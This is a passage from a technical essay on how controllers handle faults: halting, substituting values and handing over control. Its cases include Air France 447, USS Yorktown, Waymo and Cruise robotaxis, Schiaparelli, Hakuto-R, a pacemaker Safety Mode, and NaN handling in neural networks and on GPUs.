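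The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The one at the controls pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed, and left its flight envelope less than a minute after the disconnection. It hit the sea at 2:14:28. The probes had cleared long before then. The left-hand display had been wrong for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for at most 61.

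The stall warning also had a bad failure default, which was silence. Below 60 knots, the air moves too slowly past the sensors to measure the wing's angle reliably, so the computers discard those readings, and without them the warning stops. It had sounded for 54 seconds when the measured speeds fell below that limit, and it stopped while the aircraft was still in a deep stall. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, correctly, the readings became valid and the warning started again. BEA thought these stops and starts had confused the captain, who had by then returned to the cockpit. The designers had meant to prevent false alarms, but a pilot could wrongly take the silence to mean that the stall had ended.

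### Would better error handling have saved the flight?

In *Desperately Needed Remedies for the Undebuggability of Large Floating-Point Computations*, Kahan claimed that better ways to handle unanticipated events exist and would have prevented this crash. According to Scientific American, he objected that the autopilot aborted and that it handed control to the pilots with no explanation of what was going on. The investigators' evidence supports the complaint about communication much better than the one about aborting.

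BEA studied 13 other flights on which an A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. On all 13, the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft stayed within its normal range of conditions, and the crew got the autopilot back. These were the flights for which investigators could obtain data, so they don't give a survival rate, but they show that the disconnection itself leaves a crew time to cope. A simulation of Flight 447 supports this. If the pilot had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, with only small changes in pitch and altitude.

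Keeping the autopilot on would have had its own dangers. On two of the 13 flights, crews re-engaged it while two speed readings agreed but were both wrong. The investigators warned that an autopilot in that situation could move the control surfaces in ways that don't suit the aircraft's real speed.

Kahan was right about communication. The computers had in effect raised an IEEE 754 flag when a check designed for events like the icing of several probes made them change their control rule, but no message on the cockpit's warning screen clearly told the pilots that the airspeeds disagreed. The screen did show a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the main risk.

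Many people have concluded instead that the crew's response and training mattered more than the disconnection, and there is a lot to support this. The co-pilots had never practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, and neither called for the procedure. But the records of the 13 other flights show no sign that those crews applied it either. On an A330 flight in 2003, outside that group, both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft pitched violently for four minutes. The investigators considered surprise a natural reaction for any crew.

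The training and design explanations overlap more than they appear to. The designers had made the pilots the fallback controller, but nobody had shown that pilots could do that job when startled, at night, with several alarms sounding. Engineers who gave this role to a simpler computer would have to prove that it could recover the aircraft from its state at handover.

Kahan's claim is strongest if it means that a computer should have carried out the pilots' procedure, which is largely to set pitch and thrust from a table. Neither setting needs an airspeed reading, and the inertial units, which measure pitch, were working. Freezing the last values would not have been quite enough. The aircraft was slowing slightly when its thrust locked at 84% on the scale the pilots use, and level flight needed 95%. A fallback that held the table's values for about a minute would probably have saved the aircraft.

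That would be a handover to a simpler controller, though, and has little to do with the arithmetic exceptions on which Kahan based the general argument. The false airspeeds were ordinary numbers, so no calculation failed, and the computers detected the fault only by comparing readings from different probes.

The French courts have since moved the blame further from the pilots. On 21 May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026). In 2023, a lower court had found "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the accident (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). Prosecutors concentrated on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier sensor problems, and both companies said they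 would appeal again (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). The case was more about how well the companies had prepared for the autopilot to disconnect than about whether it should have done so.

### The USS Yorktown

Kahan also cited the cruiser USS Yorktown, which lost its propulsion off Cape Charles, Virginia, on 21 September 1997. The Navy was using the ship to test whether standard office computers could run its machinery with a smaller crew. In Kahan's account, a crewman accidentally left a database field blank, the program treated the blank as zero and divided by it, and the resulting abort crashed Windows NT and then every console on the ship's network.

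Navy officials described the start of the failure differently in Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998). The control system was failing to show that a fuel valve was closed, and a petty officer trying to calibrate it entered a zero on purpose. The database overloaded, and the network and 27 terminals crashed. The ship was dead in the water for nearly three hours.

It is doubtful whether Windows was to blame. In Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998), the control system's maker denied that Windows had played any role and added that the control code was written in Ada. The maker had an interest in the matter, since several foreign navies were using or planning to use newer versions of its system. The missing protection is less disputed. The officer who commanded the ship during most of the trial said the team had deliberately left out the data-field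 checks that a finished system would have. Even so, the Navy's testers had found no major deficiencies that March.

The engineer Anthony DiGiorgio thought the computers should have kept running. In Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998), he says that a $2.95 calculator returns zero when someone divides by zero and then continues with its next instruction. Most calculators actually show an error and wait for the user to clear it. But he is right if he means that one valve's calibration figure should not be able to stop a cruiser's engines.

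This makes the Yorktown a better example for Kahan than Air France 447. An arithmetic exception did occur, in a minor calculation, and the halt spread to functions that were working properly. Ariane 5 failed in the same way. Almost any substitute value would have kept the ship moving, and so would a barrier between the database and the propulsion controls.

The crew's knowledge mattered here too, mainly because it affected how long the halt lasted. The maker sent a workaround within two hours of the ship's request for help. A petty officer later explained that the fix was to change the zero to any other number, after which "everything comes right back up". A crew that already knew this might have restored the system in minutes. Restarting the computers with the zero still in place would presumably have crashed them again.

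The Yorktown's commanding officer was fairly relaxed about the incident, pointing out that ships do go dead in the water and that crews train for it. That attitude is reasonable in open water on a quiet day, and the ship reached Norfolk under its own power. But drifting is safe only while nothing is near the ship, and the same three hours dead in the water could have destroyed it in a battle or in a storm blowing it toward rocks.

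### Driverless cars that stop in the road

For a driverless car, stopping is the standard answer to uncertainty, and a single car that stops at a junction seldom hurts anyone. San Francisco found out what happens when hundreds do it together. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city and put out its traffic lights. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, had 829 cars in the affected area that day. They came to a standstill for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions, or almost twice per car, according to Waymo figures in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). (The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that number counts stoppages rather than cars.)

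In 96% of these stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to fetch it. Staff had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. The city's records are incomplete, because its employees were busy with the emergency, but some of the delays they noted are serious:

- A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third stood in the way at the substation fire itself.
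- One public transit vehicle waited 41 minutes behind a Waymo car.
- Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold.

Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Reports to the city peaked over the next two hours, so the suspension did not quickly clear the streets.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights on the day of the blackout. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before going, and the blackout produced so many requests at once that answers came late, according to a Waymo statement quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The waiting cars had not broken down, but some of them blocked others.

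Some invented numbers show how such a system fails. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car requests help once an hour, about 13 requests arrive every minute and nobody waits long. Now suppose a blackout makes each moving car request help every ten minutes. Requests arrive at 80 a minute, twice as fast as the staff can answer them. The queue grows until 400 cars are standing still, because the other 400 then send only 40 requests a minute. Half the fleet is then blocking the road at any moment, and each stopped car waits ten minutes for an answer.

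The shortage of remote staff is a common-cause fault, like the shared program in Ariane's two inertial units. Remote workers are an adequate fallback when cars need them independently, but a blackout makes all the cars need them at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen cars could block roads after an earthquake. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo described changes to its driving software and better training for its hotline staff, but it declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, which largely determines whether the same thing can happen again.

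Robotaxis have continued to stop in the wrong places. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Even a stopped car can wait only as long as its battery lasts, and some ran out of charge and had to be towed. Waymo suspended service again in November after several cars caused jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

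There is a good argument for accepting these stoppages. In a summary of a CNN investigation, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) notes that Waymo's data show its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. A car that crosses a dark junction when unsure might lose some of that advantage. But crash statistics don't count a patient who waits 40 minutes for an ambulance, and the harm from stopping grows faster than the fleet, because traffic can pass one stopped car but several can block a street.

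### The Cruise collision

A car that pulls over avoids the hazard of stopping in the road, but pulling over can also injure people. The worst accident so far to involve this manoeuvre took place in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit the pedestrian and stopped. It then moved off to reach the side of the road, dragging the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

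Cruise had programmed its cars to leave the traffic lane after certain kinds of collision. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, after which the cars were meant to pull over. The car had in fact run into someone and should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month to change how the software responded to collisions. By then California had suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

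Both defaults have therefore done harm in the same city. Cars that stayed put delayed an ambulance, and a car that moved to a "safe" place dragged a person along the street. The roadside is usually a better place for a damaged car than a traffic lane, but the car has to get there, and the fault that triggers the move may also have impaired its ability to detect what is around it.

Suppose that dragging a person is roughly 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. Moving straight after an impact is then the better choice only if the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 10,000. The chance may well be that low after a confirmed scrape against a parked van. It is almost certainly higher after an impact that the software cannot classify with confidence, so the car should stay still until a person has checked. When a car has merely lost its way at a dark junction,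 with no collision, the comparison favours moving.

### What the rules demand

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines a safe state as an operating mode, in case of a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. This mode can be a standstill, but it can also be slow driving or steering without power assistance. Like the other main safety standards, ISO 26262 does not simply require engineers to switch the controller off. It defines the time between a fault and a possible hazard as the fault-tolerant time interval. If the vehicle cannot reach its safe state within that interval, engineers have to specify an "emergency operation" that keeps risk acceptable until it does. Designers who follow this procedure have to consider what the vehicle will do after the controller stops, which Ariane's specification did not address.

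IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of industrial machines, similarly distinguishes three ways to stop. A machine can cut the power to its motors at once, use the power to brake and then cut it, or brake and keep the power on. An arm holding a heavy load may need the third, since without power the load could drop.

Rules for automated driving use the term "minimal risk condition". SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition mentions no other risk and does not specify where the car stops, so a standstill in a traffic lane can qualify. By this definition, many of the cars standing at San Francisco's dark junctions had reached a minimal risk condition.

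UN Regulation No. 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system on a motorway to first ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, after ten seconds or more the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 kilometres an hour, but later amendments raised the limit to 130. From that speed, braking at 4 m/s² takes nine seconds and about 160 metres. Ten seconds is long compared with the time available on Flight 501, but it is only useful if the automated system can keep steering throughout. A system that has failed completely can't do so, and the regulation therefore in effect requires a controller that keeps working after most faults.

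San Francisco's agencies want rules that cover whole fleets as well as individual cars. In the February 2026 filing, SFMTA asked California's regulators to make operators write emergency plans, test them with local agencies and update them as their fleets grow. It also asked for public data on the number, length and location of stoppages. Waymo treats that data as confidential. City officials expect operators to obey a state law on how driverless cars deal with emergency crews, including electronic boundaries that keep cars away from an emergency scene. A car already stopped inside such a boundary must still be able to leave.

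Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". A stop button that cuts off an AI-controlled ventilator does not meet the "safe state" condition unless something else keeps the patient breathing. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, is weaker. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans", but the article does not require a fallback.

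Most of the Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

For cars and aircraft, the Act's scope matters more than its dates. The duty to halt in a safe state applies least directly to vehicles, aircraft, trains and ships, which are the hardest machines to halt safely. They have their own approval laws, and the Act does not apply Articles 14 and 15 to them directly. It only requires the Commission to take the requirements in those articles into account when it writes new rules under the approval laws.

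## When the substituted value is itself the hazard

Where stopping is dangerous, a controller has to keep acting after a sensor fails, so designers usually give it a substitute value, such as the last good reading, the largest value the sensor can report, or an estimate computed from other instruments. Each of these is a guess, and the harm it does depends on how far it is from the true value and whether the parts of the system that use it treat it as a guess.

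### A remembered value on Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. The upset injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traced it to a flaw in how the flight computers replaced bad readings.

The computers used the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, to tell whether the aircraft was close to a stall. Three units supplied readings of it, and the computers normally averaged those from units 1 and 2. They also compared both readings with the median of all three. If either differed too much from the median, the computers ignored both for 1.2 seconds and used the last valid value. If a unit's reading stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected that unit altogether. The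 angle of attack hardly changes during 1.2 seconds of level cruise, so the last valid value was a good substitute.

The weakness lay in what happened when the 1.2 seconds ran out. For one sample, the computers averaged whatever units 1 and 2 were sending, without comparing them with unit 3 and without the usual limit on how fast the figure could change. On this flight, unit 1 was sending short false spikes, and one of them was present at that instant. Airbus reproduced the sequence in simulations:

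| Moment | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Figure the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| The next 1.2 seconds | First spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| End of the 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, second spike | 2.3° | About 26° |

An airliner would be stalling at an angle of attack of 26 degrees, so two protective functions pushed the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sticks had no effect on pitch. The aircraft lost 690 feet, and a second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later.

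Averaging also helped hide the error. If the averaged value had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a simpler control rule that lacked one of the two protective functions. The spike alone was well over that limit, but averaging it with a correct reading brought the result under 30 degrees. For most other measurements, the aircraft used the middle of its three values, which would have discarded the spike. The designers chose an average here because of the airflow around the sensors.

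Airbus had rewritten this part of the software in 1991 and 1992, after a problem in flight tests. Its safety assessment listed a false high angle of attack as a hazard, but nobody identified this way it could occur. The units' manufacturer had not identified repeated spikes as a possible failure. The ATSB thought engineers could probably have found the flaw by testing the software with every kind of input, especially when it switched modes.

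The scheme nearly always worked. In 2006, the same fault produced spikes for half an hour on another flight, with no reported effect on the aircraft's path. Qantas 72 was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate that certification guidance allowed for a failure of this severity.

### Errors that add up

A false angle of attack stops mattering soon after the true one returns. The same is not true of a gyroscope reading, because the computer adds these readings up to work out which way the vehicle is pointing:

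new attitude = old attitude + rotation rate × time

Suppose a gyroscope can measure up to 100 degrees per second. A jolt briefly exceeds this limit, and the program then holds the reading at 100 for one second while the true rate averages 20. The program calculates a turn of 100 degrees, but the vehicle has turned only 20, so the attitude estimate is wrong by 80 degrees. The gyroscope then recovers and every later reading is correct, but the error remains because the program adds each new change to a wrong starting point.

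The size of the error depends on how long the substitution lasts. Over 15 milliseconds, the same false reading would produce an error of only 1.2 degrees. Errors in acceleration can be worse, because the computer integrates acceleration twice to estimate position. If a reading is too high by 1 m/s² for one second, the estimated speed stays wrong by 1 m/s, and after another minute the estimated position is wrong by about 60 metres.

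An error of this kind destroyed Schiaparelli, a European test lander that reached Mars on 19 October 2016. According to Tolker-Nielsen's summary of the inquiry for ESA, *ExoMars 2016* (2017), the parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung beneath it faster than its gyroscope could measure. Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018), in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*, reported that the gyroscope saturated for one second, at about 187.5 degrees per second. The measuring unit raised a flag, and while the flag stayed up, the guidance software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate.

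The lander was actually swinging back and forth about two and a half times a second, so most of its motion cancelled out, while the assumed rate added up to more than half a turn. By the end, the attitude estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.

The swinging soon died away, and the lander descended normally until its radar came on. The radar measured the distance to the ground along its beam, and the software multiplied this by the cosine of the beam's estimated angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so the software would convert a true height of 3.7 kilometres to roughly 3.6 kilometres below ground.

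The software then released the parachute because the estimated altitude was below the release limit. The thrusters were to fire until the lander's energy, calculated from its height and speed, fell below a threshold. The large negative height had already put the calculated energy far below that threshold. The thrusters stopped after three seconds instead of 30, and the lander fell the remaining 3.7 kilometres and hit the surface at about 540 kilometres an hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

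The software compared the radar data with its own estimates, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. But the designers had considered only faults in the radar, and they knew that the lander could not land without it. They had therefore programmed the software to accept the radar data after a few seconds of disagreement. It then combined a correct distance with a wrong attitude estimate, even though the radar echoes showed that the lander was not upside down. The inquiry recommended basic checks, for example that altitude can't be negative and can't drop from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second.

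The project team believed that the flag would stay set for 15 milliseconds, but nobody measured the duration when the unit was delivered. Even at 187.5 degrees per second, 15 milliseconds would have produced an error of less than 3 degrees. The investigators thought the landing would probably have succeeded with an error that small.

### A correct reading rejected as faulty

The first Hakuto-R lander, built by the Japanese company ispace, failed in nearly the opposite way at the Moon in April 2023. As it flew over the rim of a crater, the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude jumped. ispace (2023) reported that the software treated the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor's altitude data from then on. That left the lander with its own altitude estimate, which, according to SpaceNews, the computer calculated from an inertial measurement unit and which had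 agreed with the sensor until then.

The lander slowed to less than 1 metre a second and stood upright, as it should have done just above the surface. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was still about 5 kilometres up. At that speed the descent would have taken well over an hour, and the lander ran out of fuel on the way and fell.

ispace had added the filter to protect the lander from a broken altitude sensor, which is a sensible precaution. But the company changed the landing site after the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. Ariane 5's engineers had likewise never tested their inertial units on the new rocket's trajectory.

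The A330 resumed using its sensor readings after 1.2 seconds without checking them. Hakuto-R's filter had the opposite flaw, because it never accepted its sensor's readings again. A better filter would have kept checking whether the rejected readings looked like real terrain, which produces a jump and then readings that change smoothly, at a rate that matches the lander's speed. Some broken sensors might also produce this pattern, so the check would not be enough on its own. But the lander's estimated altitude had also reached zero without contact with the ground, which was evidence against the estimate.

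### A NaN that became a steering command

In October 2020, a driverless car in the Roborace series received permission to start its lap, turned right and drove into a wall. An engineer from the team, which represented the Schaffhausen Institute of Technology in Switzerland, explained the crash in a Reddit post, which is copied in AudiMan2011's forum thread *RoboRace*.

While a human driver was bringing the car to the start line, a short spike in the controller's inputs apparently turned the steering command into NaN, the IEEE 754 value for an invalid result. The team had checks meant to trigger emergency braking if part of the system failed or stopped producing output, but the checks handled only numbers and let the NaN through.

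The command then went to the steering over the car's data network, whose message format cannot represent NaN. The command became an ordinary, very large number, and the steering locked fully to the right. Any component could have recognised the command as invalid before this conversion, but afterwards it looked like a request for an extremely sharp turn.

The operators could have seen the problem too. *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020) quotes the engineer as saying that the NaN appeared on the monitors among some 1,500 other values, while all the failure indicators were green. The car was still waiting to start, so keeping it stationary would have been safe.

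All of this comes from one engineer, who posted while the team was still investigating the cause of the spike. The engineer's account of the checks is more reliable because it describes the team's own design.

### Fixed settings in a pacemaker

A pacemaker can substitute a whole set of values. If the computer in a Boston Scientific Accolade pacemaker resets three times within 48 hours, the device switches to "Safety Mode", in which it paces at 72.5 beats a minute with strong, 5-volt pulses. Doctors cannot change these settings. Boston Scientific's *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (2024) warned that the voltage of some batteries made before September 2018 could dip and cause these resets when the device used more power than usual, for example to communicate with a doctor's equipment.

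These settings keep many patients safe until surgeons can replace the device, but they can harm people who depend on their pacemaker for nearly every beat. In Safety Mode, the device withholds its pulse when it senses a natural heartbeat. It measures electrical signals between the tip of its lead, in the heart, and its metal case, a distance over which it can also pick up signals from other muscles. If it registers these as heartbeats, it stops pacing. By December 2024, the company knew of two deaths among pacemaker-dependent patients whose devices had entered Safety Mode outside a clinic. It had confirmed 697 malfunctions in about 203,000 affected devices.

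The problem also occurs without this battery fault. *High‐impedance alerts with pulse generator—Lead mismatch* (2022) describes patients whose pacemakers had automatically switched to the same way of sensing. Some devices then withheld pulses because of electrical noise from the lead, and two patients with significant pauses in their pacing had early surgery.

Safety Mode is also a poor response to this fault because its strong pulses use more power, and the battery is the part that has failed. A pacemaker normally has three months of power in reserve once it needs replacing, but the company warned that a device in Safety Mode might not last that long.

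Patients may not know that their pacemaker has switched to Safety Mode. FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024) noted that only an office visit or remote monitoring can reveal the switch. Boston Scientific recommends a check at least once a year, so a patient without remote monitoring could spend months on the wrong settings.

In August 2025, Boston Scientific released an update to stop weak batteries from triggering Safety Mode outside a clinic. The update switched off the pacemaker's wireless link if the battery got too weak, which also cut off remote monitoring. According to FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, a nearby magnet could make the update misread the battery test and switch off the link unnecessarily. The company corrected this in March 2026. By then it had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries, but these figures cover the whole battery problem, not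 only the effects of Safety Mode.

For a patient who depends on a pacemaker, even badly chosen settings are usually better than no pacing. The device could in principle store fallback settings that the patient's doctor had chosen, much as Kahan proposed choosing substitutes before a calculation runs. Its designers would then have to make sure that the fault that triggers the fallback could not also damage the stored settings.

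### Conditions for a safe substitute

These cases suggest five conditions for a safe substitute:

1. It carries a mark that distinguishes it from a real reading.
2. Every part of the system that uses it checks the mark.
3. It expires, and the system checks the live reading before returning to it.
4. It suits the current state of the machine or patient.
5. The system does not add it up over time.

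| Case | Substitute | Duration | Conditions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Last valid angle of attack | 1.2 seconds | 3 |
| Schiaparelli | Gyroscope's maximum rate | 1 second | 3, 4 and 5 |
| Hakuto-R | The lander's own altitude estimate | Until the crash | 3 and 4 |
| Roborace | A very large steering command | Until the crash | 1 to 4 |
| Pacemakers | Fixed Safety Mode settings | Until replacement | 3 and, for some patients, 2 and 4 |

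The mark has to carry over to every value the system calculates from the substitute. Schiaparelli's software read the flag on the rotation rate but attached no warning to the attitude it calculated from that rate. By the time the radar came on, the flag was long gone and nothing marked the attitude as suspect.

Engineers can set a reasonable expiry time for a held value by dividing the largest error the controller can tolerate by the fastest plausible rate of change. If a controller can tolerate an attitude error of 2 degrees and the vehicle may turn at 10 degrees per second, it can hold the last attitude for 0.2 seconds. After that, something else has to take over, such as another sensor or a fallback controller. A pacemaker has no second device to take over, so its substitute settings have to last until surgery, which makes it more important that they suit the patient.

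Inertial navigation has to add up its readings, so designers must find other ways to limit the damage from a bad substitute. One way is for the computer to treat its attitude estimate as uncertain after a substitution and correct it from an independent measurement. The Schiaparelli inquiry thought that the radar could have supplied part of the missing attitude information and that a soft landing might have been possible even after the error.

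A learned controller can have a similar problem when it compares successive readings. Suppose a network estimates how fast a car is closing on the vehicle ahead from the change in distance every 0.1 seconds. The true closing speed is 10 metres a second, but the sensor freezes at 40 metres, so the estimate drops to zero. Half a second later the sensor recovers and reports 35 metres. The distance appears to have fallen by 5 metres in 0.1 seconds, which gives a closing speed of 50 metres a second. The network may first fail to brake and then brake far too hard, although the frozen distance was never wrong by more than 5 metres. Its developers need to test the return to live readings as carefully as the freeze.

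### Best-effort data and who is to blame

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's advice that sensors should never stop sending best-effort data does not by itself satisfy any of these conditions. Following it would have saved Flight 501, whose attitude data were still good, but Schiaparelli's measuring unit also kept sending best-effort data. The Ariane programme's later plan to freeze a failed unit's outputs at their last valid values also needs an expiry time.

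The faulty unit on Qantas 72 shows how much it matters whether bad data is labelled invalid. The unit labelled nearly all of its inertial data as invalid, but it labelled its air data as valid, including the false angles of attack. ATSB considered the spikes that were not labelled invalid the main problem with this type of failure. The same model of unit sometimes stopped sending data altogether, a failure that engineers called "dozing" and ATSB described as benign.

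If one unit on an A330 stops sending data, two others remain. Ariane 5 had no working unit left, so losing the data was fatal. The Board's advice is therefore sound for the last remaining source of a measurement, provided the sensor marks its data as doubtful. When working spares exist, a sensor with doubtful data should mark the data or stop sending it.

Defenders of best-effort data can reply that the fault in these cases lay in the components that used the data. The inquiry found no sign that Schiaparelli's measuring unit had malfunctioned, and the unit had set its flag. Hakuto-R's altitude sensor was right. The Roborace controller produced a NaN, which is how floating-point arithmetic should signal an invalid result. The NaN reached the output, as Demmel and colleagues recommend for numerical libraries, but the next component did not handle it. Shutting down the sensors would not have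 helped the two landers, since each would have lost data it needed to land.

This reply is right about Hakuto-R and largely right about the race car, but elsewhere it understates the faults in the units that sent the data. On Qantas 72, the unit labelled false data as valid. On Schiaparelli, the inquiry called the flag's excessive duration the fundamental cause of the accident, so the flag itself was defective, although the guidance software also handled it badly.

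Even when the consumers are entirely to blame, relying on them is risky because there are usually many of them. Suppose ten programs use a measurement, and each has a 99% chance of handling the mark correctly, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so about one system in ten will contain a program that mishandles it. Designers can reduce this risk by checking the mark once, in a shared component that passes on either a good value or an explicit refusal.

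Some recipients of a substituted value cannot check whether it is marked as a substitute. A steering motor turns to whatever angle it receives, and a heart cannot detect whether a pacemaker is using its normal or fallback settings. An earlier component has to act on the mark, as the Roborace team intended with its emergency braking.

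## Whether a monitor can tell that a learned controller has failed

An emergency brake that relies on a flag to detect bad data can respond only if an earlier component has set that flag. Halting, substituting a safe value and handing over control all need such a signal, and a neural network seldom produces one.

A learned controller's output can be bad in three ways. The examples below are for a car whose steering turns at most 30 degrees either way.

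| Bad output | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid number | NaN or infinity | Check the command for NaN and infinity |
| Command outside physical limits | 400 degrees, or a swing from full left to full right in 0.1 seconds | Compare the command with the steering's range and speed |
| Plausible command that is wrong for the situation | 4 degrees left where the road bends right | No fixed test exists |

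Only invalid numbers and impossible commands resemble the 1996 overflow, in that a simple, fixed test can catch them on any road.

### An overflow inside a small network

A network can also turn an invalid number into a plausible command. Suppose a tiny network steers by its distance x from a wall. One unit computes 2x and another 1.5x. The network multiplies these by 0.1 and 0.12 respectively and subtracts the second product from the first. It then applies tanh, which maps any number to the range from −1 to 1, and multiplies the result by 30 degrees. It stores its numbers in a 16-bit floating-point format whose largest finite value is 65,504.

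| Reading | 2x | 1.5x | Difference | After tanh | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | 24 | 18 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 7° |
| 40,000 metres | ∞ | 60,000 | ∞ | 1 | 30° |
| 50,000 metres | ∞ | ∞ | NaN | NaN | NaN |

Both of the large readings come from a faulty sensor. At 40,000 metres one unit overflows to infinity, tanh turns the infinity into 1, and the car steers as far as it can. At 50,000 metres both units overflow and their difference is NaN, which a check can catch, so the larger error is easier to detect. In a 32-bit format neither reading would overflow and both would produce 30 degrees, so the wider format would remove the NaN, which is the only sign of the fault. A check on the reading itself would catch both errors, since no such sensor can measure 40 kilometres.

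Squashing substitutes one value for another without reporting it. In this network, tanh turns every difference above 3 into nearly the same command, so a command of 30 degrees may be a genuine response to a sharp bend or the result of an overflow. A check that runs after tanh cannot distinguish the two, so engineers who want to catch overflows have to test the sum before tanh is applied.

Clipping has the same effect, and what it does to a NaN depends on which minimum and maximum functions the programmer uses. Julia's built-in maximum returns NaN if it meets one, as Allred and colleagues show, whereas the C language's fmax returns the other number. The 2019 edition of IEEE 754 defines both versions. Suppose a programmer limits the steering with functions that drop NaN:

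- min(max(command, −30), 30) turns NaN into −30, full lock one way;
- max(min(command, 30), −30) turns NaN into 30, full lock the other way.

The two lines agree for every ordinary number, so no test with ordinary numbers would reveal the difference.

Faulty hardware can also put bad values into a network. A single flipped bit can turn a stored number into an infinity, a NaN or a very large number. *ATTNChecker* (2024) calls these very large numbers "near-INF" values and notes that no rule identifies them, so programmers have to choose a threshold for each computation. In a matrix multiplication, one bad entry can corrupt a whole row of the result. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes checking every layer's output for infinities and NaNs, and says that a real system typically halts when it finds one, as Ariane's inertial units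 did.

### What AI chips report

Programmers usually have to write these checks themselves, because the chips that run most large networks do not signal floating-point exceptions. *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024) states that graphics processors from NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, have no mechanism to detect such an exception, record it in a status register or raise a signal. NVIDIA's programming guide says that its mathematical functions do not report floating-point exceptions, and advises users who need error diagnosis to screen the inputs and outputs. In *CUDA Math Library*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that raising e to the power 1,073,741,824 produces an overflow exception in C but only returns infinity on the graphics processor.

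Not all graphics processors have this limitation. AMD's published instruction manuals describe exception flags and traps for its processors, but a program that has to run on several makes of chip cannot rely on them.

Tools can add the missing reports during development. GPU-FPX, a companion to the tracking tool that Allred and colleagues built for Julia, inserts checks into graphics-processor code. In a turbulence simulation, it found three NaNs, one infinity and two divisions by zero. This is useful for debugging, but a controller on the road still needs its own checks.

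Networks increasingly use 8-bit numbers to save time and memory, and these overflow at much smaller values. One common 8-bit floating-point format, E4M3, has a largest value of 448 and no infinity. When a program converts 1,000 to this format, the result is either 448 or NaN, depending on the programmer's setting. Another format, E5M2, has a largest value of 57,344 and an infinity, so the programmer chooses between those two results. 8-bit integers have no NaN, and networks that use them normally replace an out-of-range value with the nearest value the format can hold.

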